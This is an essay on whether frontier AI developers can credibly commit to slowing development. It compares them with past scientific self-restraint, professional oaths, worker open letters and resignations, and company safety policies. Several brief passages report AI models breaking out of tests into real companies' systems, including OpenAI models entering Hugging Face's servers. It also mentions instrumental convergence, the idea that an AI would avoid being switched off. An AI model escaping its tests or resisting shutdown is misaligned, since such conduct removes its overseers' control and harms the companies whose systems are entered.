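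In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on the conference. Because the NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research, a university that ignored the rules risked losing its grants. Some scientists still broke them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, when *Science* reported it. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after treating two patients abroad in 1980 with an unapproved gene therapy.

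Companies that took no federal money could ignore the NIH rules, but they generally said they would follow them, partly to prevent legislation. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. The moratorium and the rules probably delayed the field by two or three years at most. The scientists could therefore start with a voluntary pause of a few months and let a funder take over enforcement before commercial competition became intense.

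### Edited embryos before and after He Jiankui

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it practical to alter human embryos, and any children born from them could pass the changes on. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They did not say who would decide when those conditions had been met, and they had no power to punish anyone who went ahead.

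In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. The same week, He and several colleagues published ethical principles for this kind of work in *The CRISPR Journal*, which later retracted the paper because they had not disclosed the experiment. Anyone judging He by his stated principles would have wrongly thought him unusually conscientious.

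He Jiankui had told several scientists in the United States about his plans, according to Jon Cohen's *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust' Behind the World's First Gene-Edited Babies* (*Science*, 2019). The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and disapproved, but he remained an adviser to one of He's companies. Some of the others also tried to dissuade He, but none of them went public to stop him. The Maghribi merchants warned one another about cheats because their own money was at risk, whereas a scientist who reported a colleague could expect trouble and little reward.

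After the announcement, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China amended its criminal law in 2021 to make implanting edited embryos an offence. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it.

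In the seven years after He's announcement, no other scientist publicly reported the birth of a child from an edited embryo. This may be because of the law, the professional disgrace or because someone else had already been first. But in 2025 the start-up Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. The company said it would not proceed unless the research showed that such editing was safe.

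Scientists could still respond to He Jiankui's breach because it directly affected only a few children. If an AI developer broke a pacing agreement and built a far more capable model, its rivals might not be able to respond in time.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops.

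Ornes recounts that at a 2019 workshop, about 30 scientists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as a project that the US National Science Foundation should fund. Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started looking into the risks. In 2022 he took his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman put the same concerns to immunologists and ecologists, who did not reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was inviting experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

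That December, the group published its warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The group included scientists who had shared a $3 million grant to work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. One of them, Kate Adamala, said she was embarrassed not to have noticed the danger first. These scientists were arguing against their own projects, and Henrich's theory would predict that this kind of sacrifice persuades onlookers. They had also become convinced of the danger by trying to refute it, which should make their belief less likely to become dogma.

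These scientists have given up little so far by holding back. "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous," the biochemist Sebastian Oehm told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, while mirror molecules, he said, are useful and not very dangerous. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, the research institute where one of the group's leading members works, recommends that work on the molecules continue. By contrast, AI developers expect to earn the most from the models they might agree to delay.

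By late 2026 the warning had attracted wide support but little enforcement:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities had refused to fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The main British research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
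- An American and a Chinese organisation, NTI and CACDA (2026), had issued a joint statement after unofficial talks of the kind that scientists held across the Cold War divide. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) quotes their view that mirror organisms "should never be created".
- The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with a co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was preparing recommendations for governments.

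Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and in July BBC Science Focus reported that it knew of no group trying. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years, so the norm against making one has not yet been tested on anyone who could profit by breaking it. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the synthetic biologist John Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its own mirror life will be completely safe. That company would resemble an AI developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals.

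Scientists also disagree about where this research should stop. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China thinks a mirror ribosome could help make medicines and is still far from being alive. Others question the danger. The biochemist David Perrin argues that some common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. One view at a US National Academies workshop was that it was premature to identify ways to reduce the risk.

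Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that there are few reliable early signs of a breach and that prevention may be impossible once a mirror organism exists. They therefore want monitoring and verification as well as shared norms. They also recommend that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. Few AI developers profess such unconditional restraint, which is easier to promise for mirror life because being first to create it would bring so little benefit.

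### Whether codes and oaths change behaviour

Professions also try to influence their members' everyday conduct with written codes. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving decisions such as whether to report a problem with a product. Telling participants to consider the code made no detectable difference to their answers.

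The scenarios were hypothetical, and some participants may already have shared the code's values. A real dilemma might also last long enough for colleagues to discuss the code. But if the code did not change people's answers when the right choice required no sacrifice, there is little reason to expect it to restrain them when they would have to give up a great deal.

Oaths have more support, perhaps because they require a personal promise. *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet et al., 2019) found that people who had signed an oath to tell the truth told about half as many lies as people who had not, when the experiment's instructions explicitly called false statements lies. The effect was weaker when the instructions used neutral language.

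The largest test is *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2024), by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues. They asked 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to report income in a game where they could keep more money by evading tax. Of the 21 oaths tested, 10 clearly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, and experts could not reliably predict which oaths would work.

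Even a modest improvement could matter in the race game. Suppose each of four rivals has a 20% chance of racing and an oath halves it. The chance that all four pace rises from 41% to 66%, which is enough for a developer with *k* = 3 to pace too. However, participants in these experiments gave up small sums moments after promising to, while a chief executive would have to keep the oath years later, with billions of dollars at stake.

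The Dutch bankers' oath is a better guide to what happens at work. Since 2015, everyone employed by a bank in the Netherlands has had to promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first. For *The Banker's Oath and Financial Advice* (2023), Utz Weitzel and Michael Kirchler sent trained testers posing as customers to 201 financial advisers. The testers created a conflict between the customer's interests and the bank's. Advisers were less likely to favour the bank when the tester mentioned the oath.

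All Dutch bankers must take the oath, so this experiment could test only the effect of a reminder. It suggests that a promise works better when the person it protects mentions it. The oath's penalties may also matter. A disciplinary body can fine bankers up to €25,000 and bar them from the industry for up to three years.

A professional identity can also make people less honest. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal had 128 employees of a large international bank toss coins in private and report the results for money. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of tosses, while those who had answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6%. A later study of bankers in other regions did not find the same effect, so the effect may depend on workplace culture. Reminding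 AI researchers of their profession could likewise make them think of safety or of being first.

### What a licence adds

Doctors have an oath too, but they also need a licence. In Britain the medical register is public, and a doctor who loses registration cannot legally practise at any hospital in the country. American state boards share their decisions through a national database, which makes it harder for a doctor who loses a licence in one state to start again in another. In the earlier formula, licensing increases *L*, the loss on being caught, from one job to a whole career. Losing a licence resembles exclusion from the diamond trade, except that the state enforces it.

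American doctors' part in executions shows what happens without that threat. The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part, but the association can only expel its own members, and some states protect participating doctors from losing their licences. In *Physicians' Willingness to Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (2001), Neil Farber and colleagues found that 41% of the doctors who answered their survey would carry out at least one of the actions the code prohibited, and that only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

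A licence also helps employees resist an employer. A doctor can refuse an order to falsify records by pointing out that obeying it could end her career, and the hospital knows any replacement would face the same risk. An AI researcher who refuses to work on a reckless project lacks this protection, since a colleague without the same scruples can take over.

No professional body can bar someone from AI research as a medical regulator can bar a doctor from practising. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it six years later, after only 81 people had taken it. Licensing AI researchers would require a law, and critics could object, as the economist Milton Friedman did about medicine, that professions use licensing to keep out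 competitors. Licensing would also become less effective as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people could stop a project by refusing to work on it.

### Which of these conditions AI development meets

| Case | What scientists gave up | Rivalry | How others would learn of a breach | What backed the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | The chance to publish first | Strong | In print, too late to undo it | Personal appeals |
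| Fission, 1940 | Prompt publication, but not credit or research | Softened by a common enemy | Editors saw papers before printing them | Journals and the war |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments for seven months, then some speed | Strong and increasingly commercial | Colleagues, publications and the press | Federal grants from 1976 |
| Edited embryos, before 2018 | The chance to be first | Strong for a few scientists | Only if someone in the know spoke up | Statements and weak guidelines |
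| Mirror bacteria | A distant project with few uses | Weak so far | Few early signs | Some funders and public commitments |

Restraint worked best when it required scientists to give up little and they needed something from an institution that could refuse them. Physicists in 1940 needed journals, and biologists in 1976 needed grants. He Jiankui got as far as he did without needing his peers' approval or help. Shared conviction still mattered, because Breit and Berg had to persuade their colleagues before any institution would act.

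AI developers would give up much more by slowing down than the scientists who restrained themselves did. They don't depend on journals or public funders, because they can raise money from investors and release models themselves. Their most advanced work also happens inside the company, where a breach would be harder to spot than a published paper. Unlike the physicists of 1940, they disagree about how urgent the danger is.

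In one respect, restraint is easier to enforce in AI than in recombinant DNA research, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, whereas hundreds of laboratories could do the DNA experiments. Those companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so a government, or perhaps the chip suppliers, could make access to chips conditional on following the rules, as the NIH did with research funding. The voluntary White House accord doesn't do this, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal supervision to back it.

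The biologists at Asilomar paused before the NIH wrote its rules. They could go first because they were giving up only a few months and the leading laboratories stopped together. AI developers could try a pause of similar length while a regulator prepared to take over, but the regulator would need a deadline. Without one, each company would have to keep trusting its rivals while giving up more the longer it waited.

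## Whether AI workers share convictions that cross company lines

Paul Berg could ask biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments because they already thought of themselves as one profession. AI workers have weaker professional ties. They need no licence, and many own shares in the company that employs them. But they change employers often and write papers with people at rival companies, and in July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a statement about the pace of AI development. If they feel loyal to a wider community as well as to their employers, they could help rivals trust each other by refusing to take part when their company breaks its commitments.

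### What 1,171 people signed

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not yet ask any company to slow down, and they promise nothing themselves, so they can keep making models more capable without breaking a commitment. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause.

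A 28 July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, but also recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's SpaceX was the one conspicuous absence. He also reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of how many people at each company signed.

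| Company | Signers on 28 July | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares may understate support among the people who matter most to a company's research. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. Still, almost half the signatures came from one company.

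OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it safely, and perhaps please their managers, even if they cared nothing about the risk. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Rivals can tell from an anonymous signature that somebody at a company is worried, but not whether that person has any say over what the company does.

The signers disagree about whether AI development should slow or stop. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and made accelerationist followers a promise to fight any permanent pause. Mowshowitz considers the vague wording a strength because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. Nate Soares, of the Machine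 Intelligence Research Institute, objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models that hack companies to the end of humanity. The signers would disagree again as soon as someone had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to build.

### What staff have fought for before

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The number of signatories grew to about 4,000, and around a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest restrained Google for almost seven years, until the company dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, but it did not restrain Google's competitors. Other contractors, including Palantir, took on the Maven work.

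OpenAI's staff showed far more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days. Many employees thought the board had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors they opposed were responsible for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

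In June 2024, only 13 people signed the next letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signers asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

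Two years later, three of the 13 appeared on the pacing list. Neel Nanda was still at Google, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both worked at OpenAI, were now at Anthropic. Saunders and Ziegler were still concerned after changing employers, though two people are a tiny sample.

Early in 2026, employees of competing companies supported the same limits on how the Pentagon could use AI, which is closer to what a pacing agreement would need. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their own leaders to refuse as well. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The Decoder reported that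 more than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to set the same limits. The open letter eventually had nearly 900 signers, and in March employees of rival companies backed Anthropic in court, according to Fortune (2026).

These employees were asking their companies not to take advantage of a competitor's restraint. In the race game's terms, they wanted the internal cost *k* to apply to betraying an outsider. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway and said the deal included similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. The episode is good evidence that some convictions cross company lines, though it concerned two specific uses of AI, not the speed of development.

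### How staff could hold a company to its word

Employees can refuse to work on a project, resign, choose a more careful employer or tell outsiders what is happening. Each of these can make it harder for a company to break a promise.

Suppose, as before, that a developer gains 2 by racing against a rival that paces, and that losing all its researchers for good would cost it 10. If a share *s* of them leave and the company can replace a share *r* of their work, its loss is

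10 × *s* × (1 − *r*).

The threat deters racing if this comes to at least 2.

| Share of the work the company can replace | Share of researchers who must leave |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 40% |
| 80% | 100% |

Above 80%, even a mass resignation would not be enough. The numbers are invented, and a few people with rare knowledge may matter more than hundreds of others. But the example suggests why OpenAI's staff could force a decision in 2023, and why a few resignations usually cannot force one.

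AI is making researchers easier to replace. Nolan reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 stating that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If this continues, staff will have less power in a few years than they have now. Those who want their companies to accept binding commitments would do better to demand them soon.

Workers also face a version of their employers' problem, because a researcher who resigns alone loses a job and probably changes nothing. Employees who signed the OpenAI letter avoided this because they could see others signing and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Researchers who wanted to stop a dangerous project could coordinate in a similar way by promising to leave only if, say, 40% of their colleagues did too. But they would be unlikely to find another company willing to hire them all to develop AI more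 slowly.

Owning company shares makes leaving harder still. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported on these agreements, and OpenAI said it would not enforce them or take back vested shares. Even without such an agreement, an employee whose savings are mostly company shares loses money if a slowdown lowers their price.

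Changing employers is easier, and cautious companies benefit from it. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on other companies wanting such people back. But if the most worried researchers gather at one company, fewer remain at its rivals to object, and those rivals may become harder to trust.

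Whistleblowers usually have contracts that forbid them to share the information they need to support their warnings. The signers of the 2024 letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law. Outsiders may also be unable to judge a warning without seeing the evidence for it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how employees at technology companies repeatedly speak out, only for the company to break up their team and announce that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

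Former employees have sometimes appealed to the authorities instead. In 2025, a group of them joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The former employees could no longer be fired, but they also had less access to what was happening inside the company.

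### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. The 27-year-old researcher had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed the pacing statement in July. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

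Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. His warning is more credible because he gave up money that someone without his convictions would probably have waited for. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory gain if Anthropic suffered, but he criticised both companies, and a slowdown would probably reduce the value of both.

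He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that the pressure to race would make people cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify continuing to race.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Evan Hubinger, one of its leading safety researchers, replied publicly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as agreeing with Coxon about the danger and putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, thought the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to control superintelligence.

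Coxon and Hubinger had signed the same statement and largely agreed about the risk, but only one of them left. Someone who believes that a rival would be more dangerous can stay at a leading company with a clear conscience. Competitors therefore cannot predict what people will do about the danger just from knowing that they share a belief in it.

Within days, the heads of the biggest AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Huamani and Chan report that the resignation came before this change but do not show that it was the cause. Other events may also have contributed, since models had recently broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, and elections were approaching.

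### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not publish the details. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

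The researchers responded with a four-page letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. Each of them also described the dismissal separately:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in July, in which OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
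- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.
- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

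Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a rule with good intentions. But trust broke down even though all three researchers had signed the pacing statement, as had OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. The five had also worked together before, on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by roughly 40 people from several competing companies about preserving the ability to read a model's reasoning.

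The dispute also shows a problem for employees whose loyalties cross company lines. To reassure a competitor or an outside evaluator, they have to share information about their company, as a leaker does. Only the employer's rules distinguish the two, and the employer usually interprets those rules. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR in its November pilots. Companies could protect both their secrets and their staff by agreeing in writing on what employees may tell evaluators and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

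OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said the company had questioned him about his team's loyalty and told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a security memo he had shared with the board. Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI #8* that, if this was true, OpenAI was treating raising concerns as a threat. OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his dismissal.

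### How far researchers agree about the risks

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The survey was answered in late 2023 by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

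The respondents disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, slightly more chose a faster one (about 38%) than a slower one (35%), and 27% chose the current one, even though at least 38% of respondents saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted replied, and AI has advanced so much since then that many may have changed their minds.

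To find the source of such disagreements, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Discussion might therefore reduce some of the disagreement, though people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

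Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Julian Michael and others asked 480 language-technology researchers what they believed and what they thought the rest of the field believed. The respondents guessed that 47% of the field believed that making existing methods bigger could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. In the race game, a similar mistake about people at other companies would distort *q*, the estimated chance that a rival will pace.

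None of these surveys had a representative sample of staff at frontier companies. Researchers could survey those staff anonymously, asking what evidence would make them favour a slowdown and whether they would refuse to work for an employer that broke a pacing agreement. Their answers would be more useful to a competitor than another general statement of concern.

### Effective altruists, accelerationists and others

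Effective altruism is the closest thing to a faith with followers at several AI companies. Its adherents try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways. They have their own conferences, charities and career advisers. More than 10,000 people have pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income for life. The pledge resembles the costly commitments that strict churches require, but it is optional for members of the movement.

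Effective altruism has had ties to competing companies. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and several of Anthropic's early investors had links to the movement. But effective altruists disagree about whether someone worried about AI should join a frontier company or protest outside it. Two of the directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive had connections to the movement, and almost all of the company's staff turned against the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the movement's focus on speculative future disasters draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

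Accelerationists hold almost the opposite view of restraint. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start "effective accelerationism" under a pseudonym in 2022. Its supporters think that technological growth has done more than anything else to improve human life, and that handing control of AI to a few companies or governments is more dangerous than letting it develop freely. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down "will cost lives," because people would die of problems that AI could have solved. Someone who believes this has a negative *k* and could break a pacing agreement thinking it was the right thing to do.

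Many people in the industry fit neither description. Some worry more about surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs than about extinction. Others think AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, or that democracies must stay ahead of China. Supporters of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, want to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Willison notes that, in the same summer as the pacing statement, Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending such models. Some employees simply enjoy the research or the salary.

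People with different worldviews can support the same rule. An effective altruist, a civil libertarian and an accelerationist who distrusts governments could all object to AI-powered mass surveillance. This may be why the Pentagon dispute united staff across companies around a specific demand. Pacing is harder for all three to support, because accelerationists object to the slowdown itself. But viemccoy signed the July statement while addressing accelerationist followers, which suggests that some accelerationists might accept a temporary slowdown with a clear end.

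### The Rome Call and whether signing changes conduct

Religious bodies have tried to recruit companies directly. In February 2020, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, Cisco signed in 2024, and representatives of several Asian religions signed that July in Hiroshima.

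The Call brings competing companies and different faiths together, but it does not ask companies to give up much. It sets no limit on how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build it, and it provides no inspectors or penalties. The Vatican has some moral authority over a Catholic engineer but very little over a signatory like Microsoft, and the company's signature does not oblige the engineer to refuse any particular work.

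In June 2020, four months after IBM and Microsoft signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd explain all three decisions better than the Call does. In 2023, Microsoft laid off a team that had helped its product designers apply its AI principles, while keeping other staff who worked on responsible AI.

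Signatures on secular statements have been no more reliable. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, whereas company heads did sign a statement that year about the risk of extinction, which asked for no restrictions. Musk announced xAI less than four months after signing the pause letter.

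In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, an order of Catholic nuns who owned Amazon shares, put forward a resolution asking the company's board to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless it found that the technology did not threaten civil rights. Unlike the Rome Call, the resolution asked for a specific sacrifice. It won about 2% of the vote, and because it was only advisory, the board could have ignored it even if it had passed.

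## What AI companies have given up, and whether it is believable

A company that signs a statement gives up almost nothing, so its rivals would learn more from the sacrifices it has made. A sacrifice is good evidence of conviction if the company gave up a lot, outsiders could confirm it, the company could not easily undo it, and no other motive explains it equally well. By early December 2026, no step a frontier developer had taken to slow itself down clearly met all four conditions.

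### Promises that companies later weakened

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the industry's most generous promise to a rival, which is to help a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. The charter suggests that "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" would typically trigger this, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, although leaders of rival companies have predicted that they would build something like AGI within a few years. OpenAI may doubt their forecasts or their values. Because it judges both itself, it can keep competing without admitting that it has broken its promise.

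Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons was easier to check. It also covered other technologies mainly intended to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people." When Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the announcement, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

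Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the revised framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

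Anthropic both promised more and retracted more. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on its own. In the new policy, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and expects a delay mainly if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone.

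The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI made restraint depend more on what rivals do. In the race game's terms, a company that had promised not to race now promises only not to take advantage of a careful rival. This makes mutual pacing harder to reach, because each company again has to guess what the others will do. But a promise with an openly stated exception may be worth more than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure.

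### How companies kept their promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. They promised, for example, to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

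These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a competitor cannot rely on a promise if it has no way to check whether the other company kept it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, made a stronger commitment. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that the British technology secretary announced that the companies would not develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Each company was to publish a framework explaining how much risk was too much.

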